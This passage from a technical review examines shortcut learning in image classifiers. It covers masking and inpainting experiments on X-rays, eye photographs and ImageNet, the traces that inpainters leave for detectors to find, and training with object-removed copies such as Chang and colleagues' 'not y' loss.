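Part of the explanation may be that an X-ray shows who the patient is and how the picture was taken. In a test of this idea, a simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks scored higher without seeing the lungs, so they had also used other information.

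Some of what remains after masking may be real medical evidence, because an enlarged heart lies outside the lung outline and fluid around the lungs can too. To test how much was left, the researchers showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience. Of 35 cases in which a condition was present but the lungs were hidden, the resident found 2, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view. This makes it unlikely that the networks relied only on ordinary medical signs. But the test used one doctor and a small sample, and the resident had no information about the direction of the beam, which matters for judging heart size and fluid.

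The networks trained on complete X-rays also scored better without the lungs than with only the lungs. The study's preprint, *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), reports effusion scores of 0.86 without the lungs, 0.47 with the lungs alone, and 0.91 with everything inside the lungs' bounding box. The jump from 0.47 to 0.91 suggests that the networks use structures next to or between the lungs. The networks may have scored 0.47 partly because they reacted to the large black area, which is missingness bias again, so the score doesn't show that they ignore the lungs. Networks trained on lungs alone did well on such images, so the lungs, or at least their outline, contain information that a network can use.

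The researchers identified the pacemaker as one cue. An analysis of which regions influenced the output showed that a network used the pacemaker, along with the heart itself, as a sign of an enlarged heart. In other images, the influential regions were near the edge, where nothing would explain their effect.

If the networks had learned peculiarities of PadChest, they should do worse on X-rays from other datasets. On complete X-rays from another dataset, the networks trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, close to guessing. But the networks trained on lungs alone did about as badly, and both groups had been trained on masked images. The drop could therefore come from dataset-specific shortcuts or from the switch to complete images.

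### A shortcut inside the hidden region

The same procedure seemed to reveal no problem in photographs of the back of the eye. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a dataset of 1,345 images from three cameras, some showing glaucoma. To look for glaucoma, doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly how much of it is taken up by a central hollow called the cup. Networks trained and tested on images with the disc hidden scored 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a box. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone, cut out along its outline, scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for complete images.

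One would expect these results from a network that relies on the disc for good reasons. The researchers then enlarged the masks for either the glaucoma images or the healthy ones. Enlarging the glaucoma masks raised the score of the networks trained without the disc. For the networks trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement gave a perfect score of 1.0. Disc size isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself and varies between populations, so a network that uses it could do worse for groups with unusually large or small discs.

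The enlargement also changed how much tissue was visible around the disc, so the perfect score may exaggerate the effect of disc size. Still, the result shows a limitation of tests that hide the object. They can detect a shortcut only if it lies outside the mask, and disc size is a property of the masked region.

### Available information and used information

When a network trains on object-free images and scores above chance, the background must contain information about the label. A network trained on whole images may or may not use that information. Xiao and colleagues provide a clear example, because they tested several ResNet-50s on the same tiled backgrounds:

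| What the ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on tiled backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Tiled backgrounds | 50.3% |
| Whole photographs in the nine classes (enlarged set) | 43.6% |
| All of ImageNet | 17.8% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 14.6% |

The test images contain the same information in every row. What differs is how much of it the network learned to use.

Testing a network trained on whole images, as in the last three rows, comes closer to showing whether it uses the rest of the image, but still shows only what it does when the object is missing. A network could rely on the object whenever it is present and use the scene only when it is not. The 0.86 for X-rays without lungs therefore shows that something outside the lungs can drive the network's output, but not how much it matters when the lungs are visible. Sourget and colleagues say that their method assesses only the risk of shortcut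 learning.

A better test keeps the object and changes the background. Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, and onto one from a random class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old scene, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the background's class. The ResNet-50 trained on the enlarged nine-class set scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap was 6.0 points for the one trained on all of ImageNet and practically zero for one trained on objects with random backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues lacked this control and compared an object's own background with a random one, so their larger gaps include any benefit from the crop fitting the scene.

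The same distinction applies to camera and file-format marks, and Stojnić and colleagues measure the two separately. Ramos and colleagues tested whether such marks affect predictions, using a classifier that labels a picture by finding the most similar training images. In one arrangement, only training images of the correct class shared the test picture's JPEG setting, and in another, only images of the wrong classes did. The photographs were otherwise the same, and the matching setting could improve or worsen predictions, depending on which class shared it.

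## What marks does inpainting leave, and can a network detect them?

Scenery and camera marks are already in the original photograph, but inpainting can add new marks. People can see some of these at a glance, while others appear only in the statistics of the pixels.

### Faults in and around the hole

Several faults start with the mask. If a tight mask leaves a rim of the object behind, the inpainter may extend the rim into the hole as if it were background, which is another reason to widen the mask. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) widened the masks by 10 or 15 pixels for two models that edit only inside the mask when comparing them with *CrimEdit*, their model for removing and inserting objects.

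A slightly wider mask still misses most shadows and reflections. In one scene shown in *OmniPaint* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), none of four competing methods removed both an object and its reflection in glass.

The inpainter can also paint a new object where the old one was removed. In examples from Yu and colleagues, an inpainter based on FLUX, a large image generator, filled holes with ships, human figures and floating canisters. Jeon and colleagues say that prompts such as "empty" or "background" don't reliably prevent this. If the inpainter paints another bird into a training image labeled "no bird", the label is wrong.

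Automatic quality scores can miss such errors. ReMOVE, an existing score for object removal, gave high marks to the pictures with phantom objects. Yu and colleagues propose a different score, for which lower is better:

CFD = d_context + d_hallucination.

The first term measures how much the filled region differs from its surroundings, using features from a general vision network. For the second term, a segmentation model divides the edited picture into segments. A segment that lies wholly inside the hole may be a new object, and the less it resembles the segments next to it, the more it raises the score.

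An inpainter fills a hole using what remains visible, so the same inpainter can succeed or fail depending on whether it fills in the object or the background. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, applied the GAN inpainter DeepFill to photographs of birds. DeepFill produced realistic background when they masked the bird, but it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery when they masked the background, because only the bird remained visible. A researcher who keeps the object and inpaints a new background can therefore spread parts of the object across the image.

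Agarwal and Nguyen also compared ways of filling the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs. An ordinary classifier recognised the bird in 92.3% of the originals. It still gave the right class for 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after filling with grey, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. They conclude that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. However, a low score doesn't always mean a cleaner removal. Noise gave the lowest score even though the bird's outline was still visible, probably because the noise disrupted the classifier.

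Even a fill with the right content can have a visible seam at the edge of the mask, where its colour, sharpness or grain doesn't match the photograph. Its texture can also be wrong, in ways that depend on the inpainter.

### How inpainters differ

A network that learns mainly to reproduce missing pixels can keep its expected error low by averaging the plausible fills, which blurs texture. Yu and colleagues describe blurry or repetitive patterns as typical of such networks when the hole is large. A GAN's second network penalises blurry fills because they are easy to distinguish from photographs. GAN fills are therefore sharper, but they can contain false detail, like the new patterns Rong and colleagues saw on a dog's body.

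LaMa, which Fatima and colleagues used to empty ImageNet backgrounds, also trains against a second network but adds Fourier convolutions, which operate on the frequencies of the whole picture instead of small neighbourhoods. This helps it continue a fence or a row of tiles across a large hole. According to Yu and colleagues, LaMa mostly extends the background texture and often leaves ghostly remains because it doesn't deal with effects such as shadows.

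Latent-diffusion inpainters, such as those based on Stable Diffusion and FLUX, can invent much more convincing detail, including unwanted objects. On 300 real scenes, LaMa had a CFD of 0.35, where lower is better, compared with 0.46 for a FLUX inpainter, 0.49 for Stable Diffusion and 0.51 for MAT, a GAN inpainter designed for large holes. A newer generator is therefore not necessarily safer for removing objects from images.

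### Why pixels outside the mask change

In latent diffusion, an encoder compresses the picture into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion model fills the hole in that grid, and a decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduces a 512-by-512 photograph from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers. Even if the diffusion model leaves the grid outside the hole unchanged, the decoder has to redraw every pixel from the compressed grid.

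*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* explains what this round trip through the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) does to a picture. Treat a photograph x as scene content plus random sensor noise, and call its compressed version z. A decoder that minimises squared error produces roughly E[x | z], the average of all photographs that would compress to z. The variance of the original then splits into two parts:

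Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

Only the first part survives in the decoded picture. The compressed version has little room for random noise, so most of the noise falls into the second part and is lost, leaving the decoded picture with less fine-grained variation than the photograph. The derivation is only approximate because real autoencoders train on a mixture of objectives, but the researchers found that SDXL and FLUX also reproduce finely detailed pictures less accurately.

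To confirm the cause, they passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without inpainting anything. This alone produced 97.3% of the change that ordinary inpainting causes in the frequency spectrum outside the mask. In inpainted pictures, 43% of the total change in pixel values was outside the edited region.

These changes are usually subtle, but not always. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) found in *TGIF2* that the SDXL inpainter discoloured the entire picture. When they pasted an SDXL fill into the original, the colour mismatch was so obvious that they left such pictures out of their dataset.

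This explanation doesn't apply to GAN inpainters or LaMa, which have no such autoencoder, or to RePaint, a diffusion inpainter that works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged. But RePaint takes about nine minutes for a small picture, which is far too slow for most datasets.

### Pasting the original pixels back

The obvious remedy is to keep the inpainted pixels inside the mask and restore the original pixels everywhere else. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests this on 30,000 photographs. The table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector of AI-generated images, classified different versions of each photograph as fake.

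| Version of the picture | Classified as fake |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Sent through the autoencoder, nothing inpainted | 91% |
| Inpainted in the ordinary way | 89% |
| Inpainted, with original pixels restored inside the mask | 88% |
| Inpainted, with original pixels restored outside the mask | 11% |

The detector responded almost entirely to the round trip and hardly at all to the generated content. Two commercial detectors dropped from more than 91% accuracy to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors didn't rely on the seam either. Softening it raised Corvi2023's accuracy only slightly, from 55% to 59%.

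One software setting can determine whether edits carry the autoencoder's mark. The detector Corvi2023 was 95% accurate on the default output of Diffusers, a widely used software library, but 57% accurate when an option restricted the edit to a crop around the mask. It was 58% accurate on edits made with Photoshop's generative fill.

These detectors were ready-made, however, and a classifier can adapt to the marks in its own training images. A better test is how well networks detect the edits after training on pasted-back pictures. Four standard architectures trained on ordinary inpainting told edited pictures from originals with 82% to 98% accuracy. When both training and testing used pasted-back pictures, accuracy was between 63% and 75%. For a ResNet-50, it fell from 97% to 71%. Pasting back therefore removes the easiest cue but leaves at least one that networks can learn to detect.

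Those figures probably understate the risk for large objects, because half the masks in the benchmark covered less than about 4% of the picture, while the people in Meister and colleagues' COCO photographs filled 13% to 18% on average. B-Free, a detector designed to avoid common biases in training data, detected larger edits more often. It found 51% of pasted-back edits that covered less than 5% of the picture, 65% at 10–20% coverage, 90% at 20–40%, and 99% above 40%. An ordinary classifier may not do as well as a specialised detector, but a large fill gives it much more to learn from.

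### Finding the edited region

Pasting the original pixels back around an edit can also make the edit easier to find. Mareen and colleagues made more than 270,000 edits of 3,124 COCO photographs with Photoshop, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. For most of these inpainters, they saved both the fully regenerated picture and a version with the original pixels pasted back. They then scored tools that try to mark the edited pixels by F1, which is 1 only if a tool marks every edited pixel and no others.

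One such tool, CAT-Net, averaged 0.89 on the pasted-back pictures and 0.02 on the fully regenerated ones. Another, TruFor, scored 0.75 and 0.14. Pasting back hides an edit from a detector that relies on changes across the whole picture, but exposes it to a tool that compares regions, because the fill was produced differently from the pixels around it.

The result for CAT-Net may depend on how the files were stored, because the tool relies on JPEG compression marks. In *DinoLizer*, Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of only 0.23 for CAT-Net on an earlier version of the same dataset, but 0.80 for TruFor, which is close to the newer figure.

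Most of the edits in this dataset replace an object with another of the same kind rather than removing it. The closest match to removal is the set in which Mareen and colleagues inpainted random rectangles with an empty prompt. CAT-Net did slightly better on these rectangles than on the object edits, at 0.92 against 0.87. TruFor did worse on the rectangles, which suggests that it relies partly on object boundaries.

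Mareen and colleagues found a clearer case of this after further training TruFor on edits that followed objects. In one test picture, they had inpainted a random box in the background, but TruFor marked an untouched tennis racket. A network with high detection scores may therefore have learned which things editors usually change, rather than how to detect the traces of editing.

### New inpainters, compression and resizing

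Detectors often transfer poorly from one inpainter to another. Mareen and colleagues trained a tool on object edits made with FLUX. It scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on fully regenerated FLUX pictures and at most 0.20 on those from Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. In the tests with pasted-back pictures, one network trained on the best mixture of images reached 69% accuracy on inpainters it had seen in training and 59% on FLUX, which was new to it.

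Tools that locate inpainted regions usually learn two classes, inpainted and real. A fully regenerated background is labelled real, so the autoencoder's marks appear in both classes. Doi and colleagues got better transfer by making the regenerated background a third class. This raised their tool's average F1 over nine test sets from 0.60 to 0.64, while the best competing tool reached 0.41. Their tool scored 0.82 on edits from GLIDE, an inpainter absent from its training data, but only 0.40 on one set of regenerated pictures.

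If every edit in the training set comes from the same inpainter, a classifier can learn to rely on that inpainter's traces even if they don't transfer to others. Poor transfer matters more to someone who checks a dataset with a ready-made detector, since a negative result may only mean that the detector wasn't trained on that inpainter's edits. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.68 for three such detectors on inpainted pictures. Small masks and FLUX edits were among the hardest to detect, while edits with visible breaks in boundaries or texture were the easiest.

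Compression weakens some detectors much more than others. Fairly strong JPEG compression lowered the AUC of the three detectors in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* by no more than 0.02. The detector from Doi and colleagues was also stable, even under stronger compression. But Corvi2023's accuracy on ordinary inpainting fell from 94% to 80% after mild JPEG compression and to 77% after blurring. Training for the stable detectors included compressed images, which probably explains much of the difference. A classifier could adapt in the same way if all its training images went through the same compression.

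Less is known about resizing, although classifiers commonly work on pictures reduced to 224 pixels across. Doi and colleagues' tool no longer outperformed competing tools when they halved the size of the test pictures. Mareen and colleagues found that enlarging pictures with a generative model weakened the traces considerably. But the ResNet-50 that reached 97% on ordinary inpainting had a final feature grid of 7 by 7, which suggests it used 224-pixel input. If so, enough of the autoencoder's mark survives the reduction for a standard classifier to learn it.

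### What people notice

People and networks can detect different faults. A person can easily see a phantom ship but not a loss of sensor noise. Mareen and colleagues compared automatic ratings of visual quality with the F1 scores of two tools that mark edited regions. The tools located better-looking fills slightly more easily, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, so a convincing appearance doesn't show that an edit left no trace.

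In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 153 people judged single pictures as real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of real photographs, 63.8% of ordinary inpainted pictures and 56.2% of pasted-back ones. They could still tell pasted-back pictures from real photographs to some extent, because they classified 56.2% of the former as edited but only 28.4% of the latter. The researchers describe the 56.2% figure as close to guessing, which is too pessimistic given that difference.

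The benefit of pasting back depended on what was outside the mask. In photographs of faces where the edit was elsewhere, people's recognition of the edits fell from 70.6% to 55.1% once the original face was restored. In indoor scenes without faces, it hardly changed, from 57.9% to 57.3%. This suggests people had been noticing small distortions of the face. An editor who checks indoor pictures by eye could easily miss a change that a network finds almost every time.

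### Can inpainting isolate the effect of one object?

Inpainting has an advantage over a crude fill for testing a trained model. In one example from Agarwal and Nguyen, greying out the background of a freight car picture cut the classifier's probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there. A realistic fill usually caused a smaller drop.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to remove objects one at a time from 210 street scenes, creating a set of 3,062 edited pictures called Counter-nuScenes. They then measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a driving model. They argue that because the fill is realistic, any shift is a response to the missing object and not to rendering artefacts.

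The detection results show why realism isn't enough to support this. A realistic picture can still differ from a photograph in every pixel, and Panda and colleagues describe no step that pastes the original pixels back. They also don't report a control edit, such as inpainting an equally large patch of empty road and measuring the shift, or a second run of the unedited picture with a different random seed, either of which would be a direct check.

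Some of their results are consistent with the edit itself having an effect. Larger masks tended to shift the path more, though the correlation was only 0.25. Removing a fire hydrant shifted it by 0.54 metres on average, compared with 0.35 metres for a car. Neither result is conclusive, since large objects are often close to the vehicle and there were only 17 hydrants. The rankings were also unstable, with only 5.7% of objects keeping the same rank within their scene across three random seeds.

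The traffic light results support Panda and colleagues better. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.23 metres. Red and green lights should leave similar holes, so an editing trace alone doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers point out that a vehicle waiting at a red light has a more predictable path, so removing anything from the scene could cause a larger shift.

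They also compared the model's internal representations before and after removal, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the image-processing part of the model, the differences at the object's location were around −0.0000001, which they took as a sign that the inpainted region is more self-consistent. This measure can't be negative, so the values are probably rounding errors and don't support the claim.

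### Models designed for removal

Ordinary inpainters learn to restore hidden parts of a picture, which often contain objects. Newer removal models train on pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without an object, so they can learn to remove its shadow and reflection too.

Yu and colleagues collected 3,300 such pairs for OmniPaint and used most of them to adapt FLUX. They also distorted the masks during training so that the model would work with inaccurate outlines. On their 300 test scenes, OmniPaint's CFD was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for LaMa, the next best method. CFD is the researchers' own score, but OmniPaint also did better on most of the established ones. One of these, FID, compares the overall statistics of edited and real pictures, and lower is better. OmniPaint's FID was 51.7, compared with 88.8 for the next best method.

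CrimEdit adapts SDXL to both removal and insertion. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction for each task, ε_r and ε_i, and combines them as

(1 + w)ε_r − wε_i,

where w sets the strength. This pushes the result away from what insertion would produce, including shadows and reflections. On 100 difficult scenes, CrimEdit matched the true empty scene more closely than five other removal models did. Most of that lead was already there without the formula. A score for the similarity of image content was 94.6 for the best competitor, 96.7 for CrimEdit without the formula and 97.2 with it. Training on paired photographs therefore probably contributed more than the new way of combining predictions.

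These models mainly reduce leftover shadows and phantom objects. They don't solve the problem of hidden traces, because FLUX and SDXL both pass the picture through an autoencoder. Neither study tested its results with a forensic detector. Pasting the original pixels back would remove the autoencoder's mark from the background, but it would also restore any shadow that the model had erased outside the mask. To avoid that, the editor has to keep the new pixels where the shadow was, which makes the fill larger and easier to detect.

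## What happened when classifiers were trained on images without their main object?

Whether a classifier learns an editing trace depends largely on how researchers label the edited images and mix them with ordinary ones. Results vary when every training image lacks its main object. In the ImageNet-9 experiments, networks trained on such images learned to classify them by their scenery. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that a small convolutional network trained on pictures of almonds with the almonds removed did poorly on every test set, so neither the backgrounds nor the edits gave it much to learn from.

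More often, researchers keep the original photographs and add copies with the main object removed, giving the copies a different label. The standard example is Chang and colleagues' method, which researchers have since tested and reused.

### The "not y" loss

Let x be a photograph with label y, and let r be a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The edited copy is

x′ = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂,

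where x̂ is the fill and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula leaves every pixel outside the mask as it was, which avoids the whole-picture traces of latent diffusion.

Chang and colleagues label the copy "not y" and add this term to the training loss:

−log(1 − P(y | x′)).

If the network gives the original label a probability of 0.9 after the object is removed, the loss is 2.3. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.11 at 0.1. It doesn't specify which other class the network should choose.

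They also tried two other targets for the copies. A target of equal probability for every class did little to remove the spurious correlation. Equal probability for every class except y worked better, but not as well as the "not y" loss.

Chang and colleagues masked the main object in training images and filled the region in one of five ways: grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiled background or GAN inpainting. They used rectangular masks because an outline would have revealed the object's class. They also made copies that kept the object and its label but replaced the background with noise or shuffled pixels. For comparison, they trained networks with a saliency penalty, which discourages the output from depending on pixels outside the object's box.

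### Waterbirds with the backgrounds flipped

For Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and tested it on two sets of 2,897 images. In one set, every bird was on its usual background. In the other, every waterbird was on land and every landbird on water. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Added to training | Usual backgrounds | Flipped backgrounds |
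|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4 (0.1) | 76.1 (0.4) |
| Bird replaced by grey | 96.0 (1.8) | 81.9 (4.9) |
| Bird replaced by tiled background | 96.1 (1.1) | 81.6 (3.6) |
| Bird replaced by noise | 98.1 (0.1) | 73.2 (1.2) |
| Bird replaced by shuffled pixels | 98.1 (0.1) | 71.7 (0.6) |
| Bird replaced by GAN inpainting | 95.2 (0.1) | 85.6 (0.3) |
| GAN inpainting, noise backgrounds and saliency penalty | 94.8 (0.1) | 90.6 (0.0) |

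GAN inpainting raised accuracy on flipped backgrounds by 9.5 points and lowered it on the usual ones by 3.2. A network that relies less on the background should lose some accuracy on the usual backgrounds, because they help predict the right answer. The test images contain no filled-in regions, so recognising GAN inpainting can't directly raise the score. The gain is good evidence that object removal can reduce reliance on the background.

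The fill mattered a lot, though. Filling the object's place with noise or shuffled pixels made the network do worse on flipped backgrounds than not removing the object. Removal also doesn't explain all of the best result, since replacing the backgrounds with noise reached 80.7% by itself, with no loss on the usual backgrounds.

### An escape route

The "not y" loss doesn't prevent the problem described earlier, where a network can respond to the fill but keep using the background in unedited photographs. Chang and colleagues didn't test for this, so we can only infer from their results whether it happened.

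With nine classes, as in ImageNet-9, a network can achieve a "not y" loss of only 0.12 by giving every class a probability of 1/9 whenever it detects a fill, without using any information about the scene. The same behaviour would meet the equal-probability target perfectly, which may be why that target did so little to remove the spurious correlation.

Avoiding this problem is harder with two classes, because "not waterbird" can only mean "landbird". In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds appear on water. If every image gets a copy with the opposite label, water appears 1,241 times with each label. Land is balanced in the same way, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

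However, the background does predict the label when combined with the fill, which is the risk described earlier. Water suggests a waterbird in an ordinary image and a landbird in an edited one. A network that classifies ordinary images by background and reverses that rule for images with a fill gets 95% of both the ordinary and the edited images right.

*LGCount* (2026) describes a similar problem in object counting. It trains a model to predict a map of whichever objects a text prompt names. Researchers could pair some images with prompts for absent objects and an empty target map, but the model can fit those examples by simply switching between predicting nothing and predicting the image's one valid map. *LGCount* therefore puts two kinds of object in each training image. Joining two photographs is the easiest way to do this, but it adds a visible seam that also predicts the target.

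Even with a perfect fill, a network trained on Waterbirds could still use the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and reverse its answer when it detects no bird in the image. It would need to learn what a bird looks like, but not how the two kinds differ. A conspicuous fill makes this easier because the network can detect the fill without learning what a bird looks like.

### Do the Waterbirds results fit?

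The results for noise, shuffled pixels and GAN inpainting are what one would expect if networks used the escape route. Noise and shuffled pixels are easy to spot, and neither helped. Accuracy on the usual backgrounds stayed at 98.1% with both, which suggests that the networks still relied on the background. GAN inpainting is the hardest of the five fills to spot, and it helped the most.

Noise and shuffled pixels could have done harm because the network learned to reverse its answer on edited images. Such a network needs the background to classify both halves of the training set, so training might strengthen its background features instead of leaving them unchanged.

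The main problem for this explanation is that accuracy on flipped backgrounds rose by 5.8 points with grey boxes, which are at least as conspicuous as noise. Part of that rise may be chance, since the standard deviation was 4.9 over only three runs. Some networks may also have taken the escape route while others didn't, but Chang and colleagues don't report the runs separately.

Grey may also be a weaker signal than it looks. Chang and colleagues scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which turns grey into zero. The inside of a grey box therefore adds little to the network's first calculations, whereas noise activates many filters. With a grey box, the network may have to lower the loss mostly by changing how it responds to the background. This is speculative, and the edges of the box are still easy to detect.

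So the escape route fits four of the five fills reasonably well, if tiling counts as moderately conspicuous, but it fits grey poorly. The saliency measurements are inconclusive. Chang and colleagues measured how well the pixels that influenced the output matched the bird, and on flipped backgrounds the score was 48.8 without removal and 48.4 with GAN inpainting. Taken literally, these scores mean that the network trained with inpainting relied no more on the bird, although it was 9.5 points more accurate. But saliency was a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments. A strong saliency penalty gave the best match, 57.7, but an accuracy of only 72.4%.

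### What tiling did on ImageNet-9

The best evidence for the escape route comes from ImageNet-9. Chang and colleagues trained networks on its photographs and tested them on the originals and on three sets of composites. In the three sets, the background comes from the object's own class, a different random class, or the next class in a fixed order. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added to training | Original | Own class | Random class | Next class |
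|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Grey | 82.4 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 69.8 | 52.1 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled pixels | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| Tiled background | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| GAN inpainting | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| GAN inpainting, shuffled backgrounds and saliency penalty | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 55.5 |

On ImageNet-9, filling the object's area with grey, noise or shuffled pixels barely changed accuracy on random backgrounds. GAN inpainting raised it by 1.8 points, much less than it did on Waterbirds. This fits the arithmetic, because the escape is easier with nine classes than with two. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds but not on ImageNet-9.

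Tiling left accuracy on original photographs unchanged but lowered it by 12.2 points on composites with backgrounds from the object's own class. General damage to the network should have lowered accuracy on the original photographs too. Unlike those photographs, the composites have backgrounds that are tiled where the old object was.

A network trained on tiled copies has seen tiling only under the label "not y". If it learned that tiling plus an insect background means "not an insect", it would reject a real insect on a tiled insect background. The rule would do less harm when the background comes from another class, because it would count against a wrong answer. Accuracy did fall less with those backgrounds, by 5.0 points on random ones and 1.6 points on next-class ones.

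Chang and colleagues note that tiling did worse than no removal on this dataset but do not explain why. The explanation given here is an inference. If it is right, removing the object created a new spurious cue, which did harm because the test images happened to contain the same trace. One could check this directly by tiling an empty part of an ordinary photograph and seeing whether the probability of the correct label drops.

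Some of the ImageNet-9 results suggest that GAN inpainting reduced background reliance. Chang and colleagues measured how much a network's probability for the next class rose when an object was moved onto a background from that class. The rise was 10.1 percentage points without removal, 7.4 with GAN inpainting and 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds. Shuffled backgrounds still gave higher accuracy on all four test sets, probably because they add images in which the object is visible.

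### New camera locations

Both of these tests use composite images. For a more realistic test, Chang and colleagues used photographs of 15 classes of animal, taken by motion- or heat-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 locations. They trained on 13,553 photographs from some of the locations and tested on other photographs from the same locations and on 23,275 from new locations.

At familiar locations, AUC was 82.1% without object removal and between 83.8% and 86.2% with the five fills. At new locations, it was 70.2% without removal and between 68.9% and 70.8% with the fills. GAN inpainting scored 70.1% there, so it did not help when the backgrounds changed. The saliency penalty reached 72.2%, and combining it with tiled copies gave the best result, 74.0%.

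Chang and colleagues point out that they hadn't adapted the GAN to wildlife photographs, so better inpainting might help. A more basic limitation may be that the "not y" copies work against associations between animals and the backgrounds in the training set, but don't show the network what an animal looks like against new backgrounds.

### Two shortcuts at once

A training set can contain several spurious cues, and suppressing one might make a network rely more on another. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, and they built a dataset called UrbanCars to test for it. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background and the other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of training images.

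Li and colleagues tested the grey-box version of Chang's augmentation, along with copies in which noise replaced everything outside the car's box. They measured how far accuracy fell below its average on the training mix when one or both cues didn't match the car. The last row shows their own method, which changes the background and the other object separately.

| Training | Average accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
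|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Chang's augmentation | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Chang's augmentation removed the dependence on the other object but not on the background. Li and colleagues say it strengthened one shortcut while weakening another. That seems too strong a claim, since the background drop rose only from 15.3 to 16.0 points and they report no spread between runs. The drop with both cues unusual shrank by almost 50 points, so the augmentation did far more good than harm. Other methods showed the problem much more clearly. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised the background drop to 45.0 points while lowering the object drop to 4.8.

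The background shortcut may have survived because the boxes are rectangular. A rectangle around a car includes some of the surrounding scene, so the noise copies still show a little road or forest under the original label, but never the hydrant or the cow. If so, the rectangles that prevent mask leakage in the object-free copies are a disadvantage in the copies that keep the object.

Li and colleagues also tested Cutout, a form of random erasing. It hardly changed any of the three drops, so masking without regard to the object did little harm here but didn't help either.

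Last Layer Ensemble has a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation, plus a small classifier that detects which kind an image resembles. The method blocks that classifier's training signal from reaching the rest of the network, to keep the shared features from encoding the shortcut.

### Removing a random object

Shetty and colleagues remove objects in a way that makes the fill less useful to a network as a cue. From each COCO image they remove one randomly chosen kind of object and delete only its label. In a photograph with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, each has a one-in-three chance of being removed. A fill therefore makes any one of these labels somewhat less likely, whereas in Chang's method it always means that the original label is wrong. The fill's location can still help indicate which object was removed, for instance if it is where a keyboard would normally be.

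Mean average precision is 1 if the classifier ranks every image containing an object above every image without it. This score rose from 0.60 to 0.61 on ordinary test images and from 0.62 to 0.65 on images with a single kind of object. On UnRel, a collection of real photographs of unusual combinations, it rose from 0.50 to 0.54. These gains are modest, but the test photographs were unedited, so they contained no fill that could have helped the classifier.

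A second version explicitly trained the network to score an image with the keyboard but no monitor above one with the monitor but no keyboard. On edited test images, the network without augmentation got at least one such comparison wrong in 34% of cases. Random removal lowered this to 32%, and the explicit version lowered it to 25%. But on UnRel, the explicit version scored 0.52, below random removal's 0.54. When both trained only on images with several kinds of object, the explicit version scored higher, at 0.51 against 0.49. A large gain on edited images therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain on real ones.

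*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) found a bigger gap of this kind. It used COCO images from which *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) had removed objects with a GAN. Removing large objects often left heavy distortion. Adding the edited images to the training set raised mean average precision from 58.1% to 64.0% on edited test images, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the originals.

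Teney and colleagues attribute the gain on edited images to less reliance on objects that usually appear together. That may be right, but the same inpainter edited the training and test images, so the classifier could also have learned to use traces the inpainter left. The gain was only 1.2 points on edited images with combinations of objects that never occurred in training. The classifier received one averaged feature vector per image from a separate fixed network, which would have limited its access to fine detail but not necessarily to large distortions.

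Shetty and colleagues found that removing an object affected a segmentation model's results for only a few particular classes. They argue that artefacts were not responsible, because artefacts would have caused errors after every removal. This is reasonable for a model that has never trained on edited images, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them ignores the filled-in regions.

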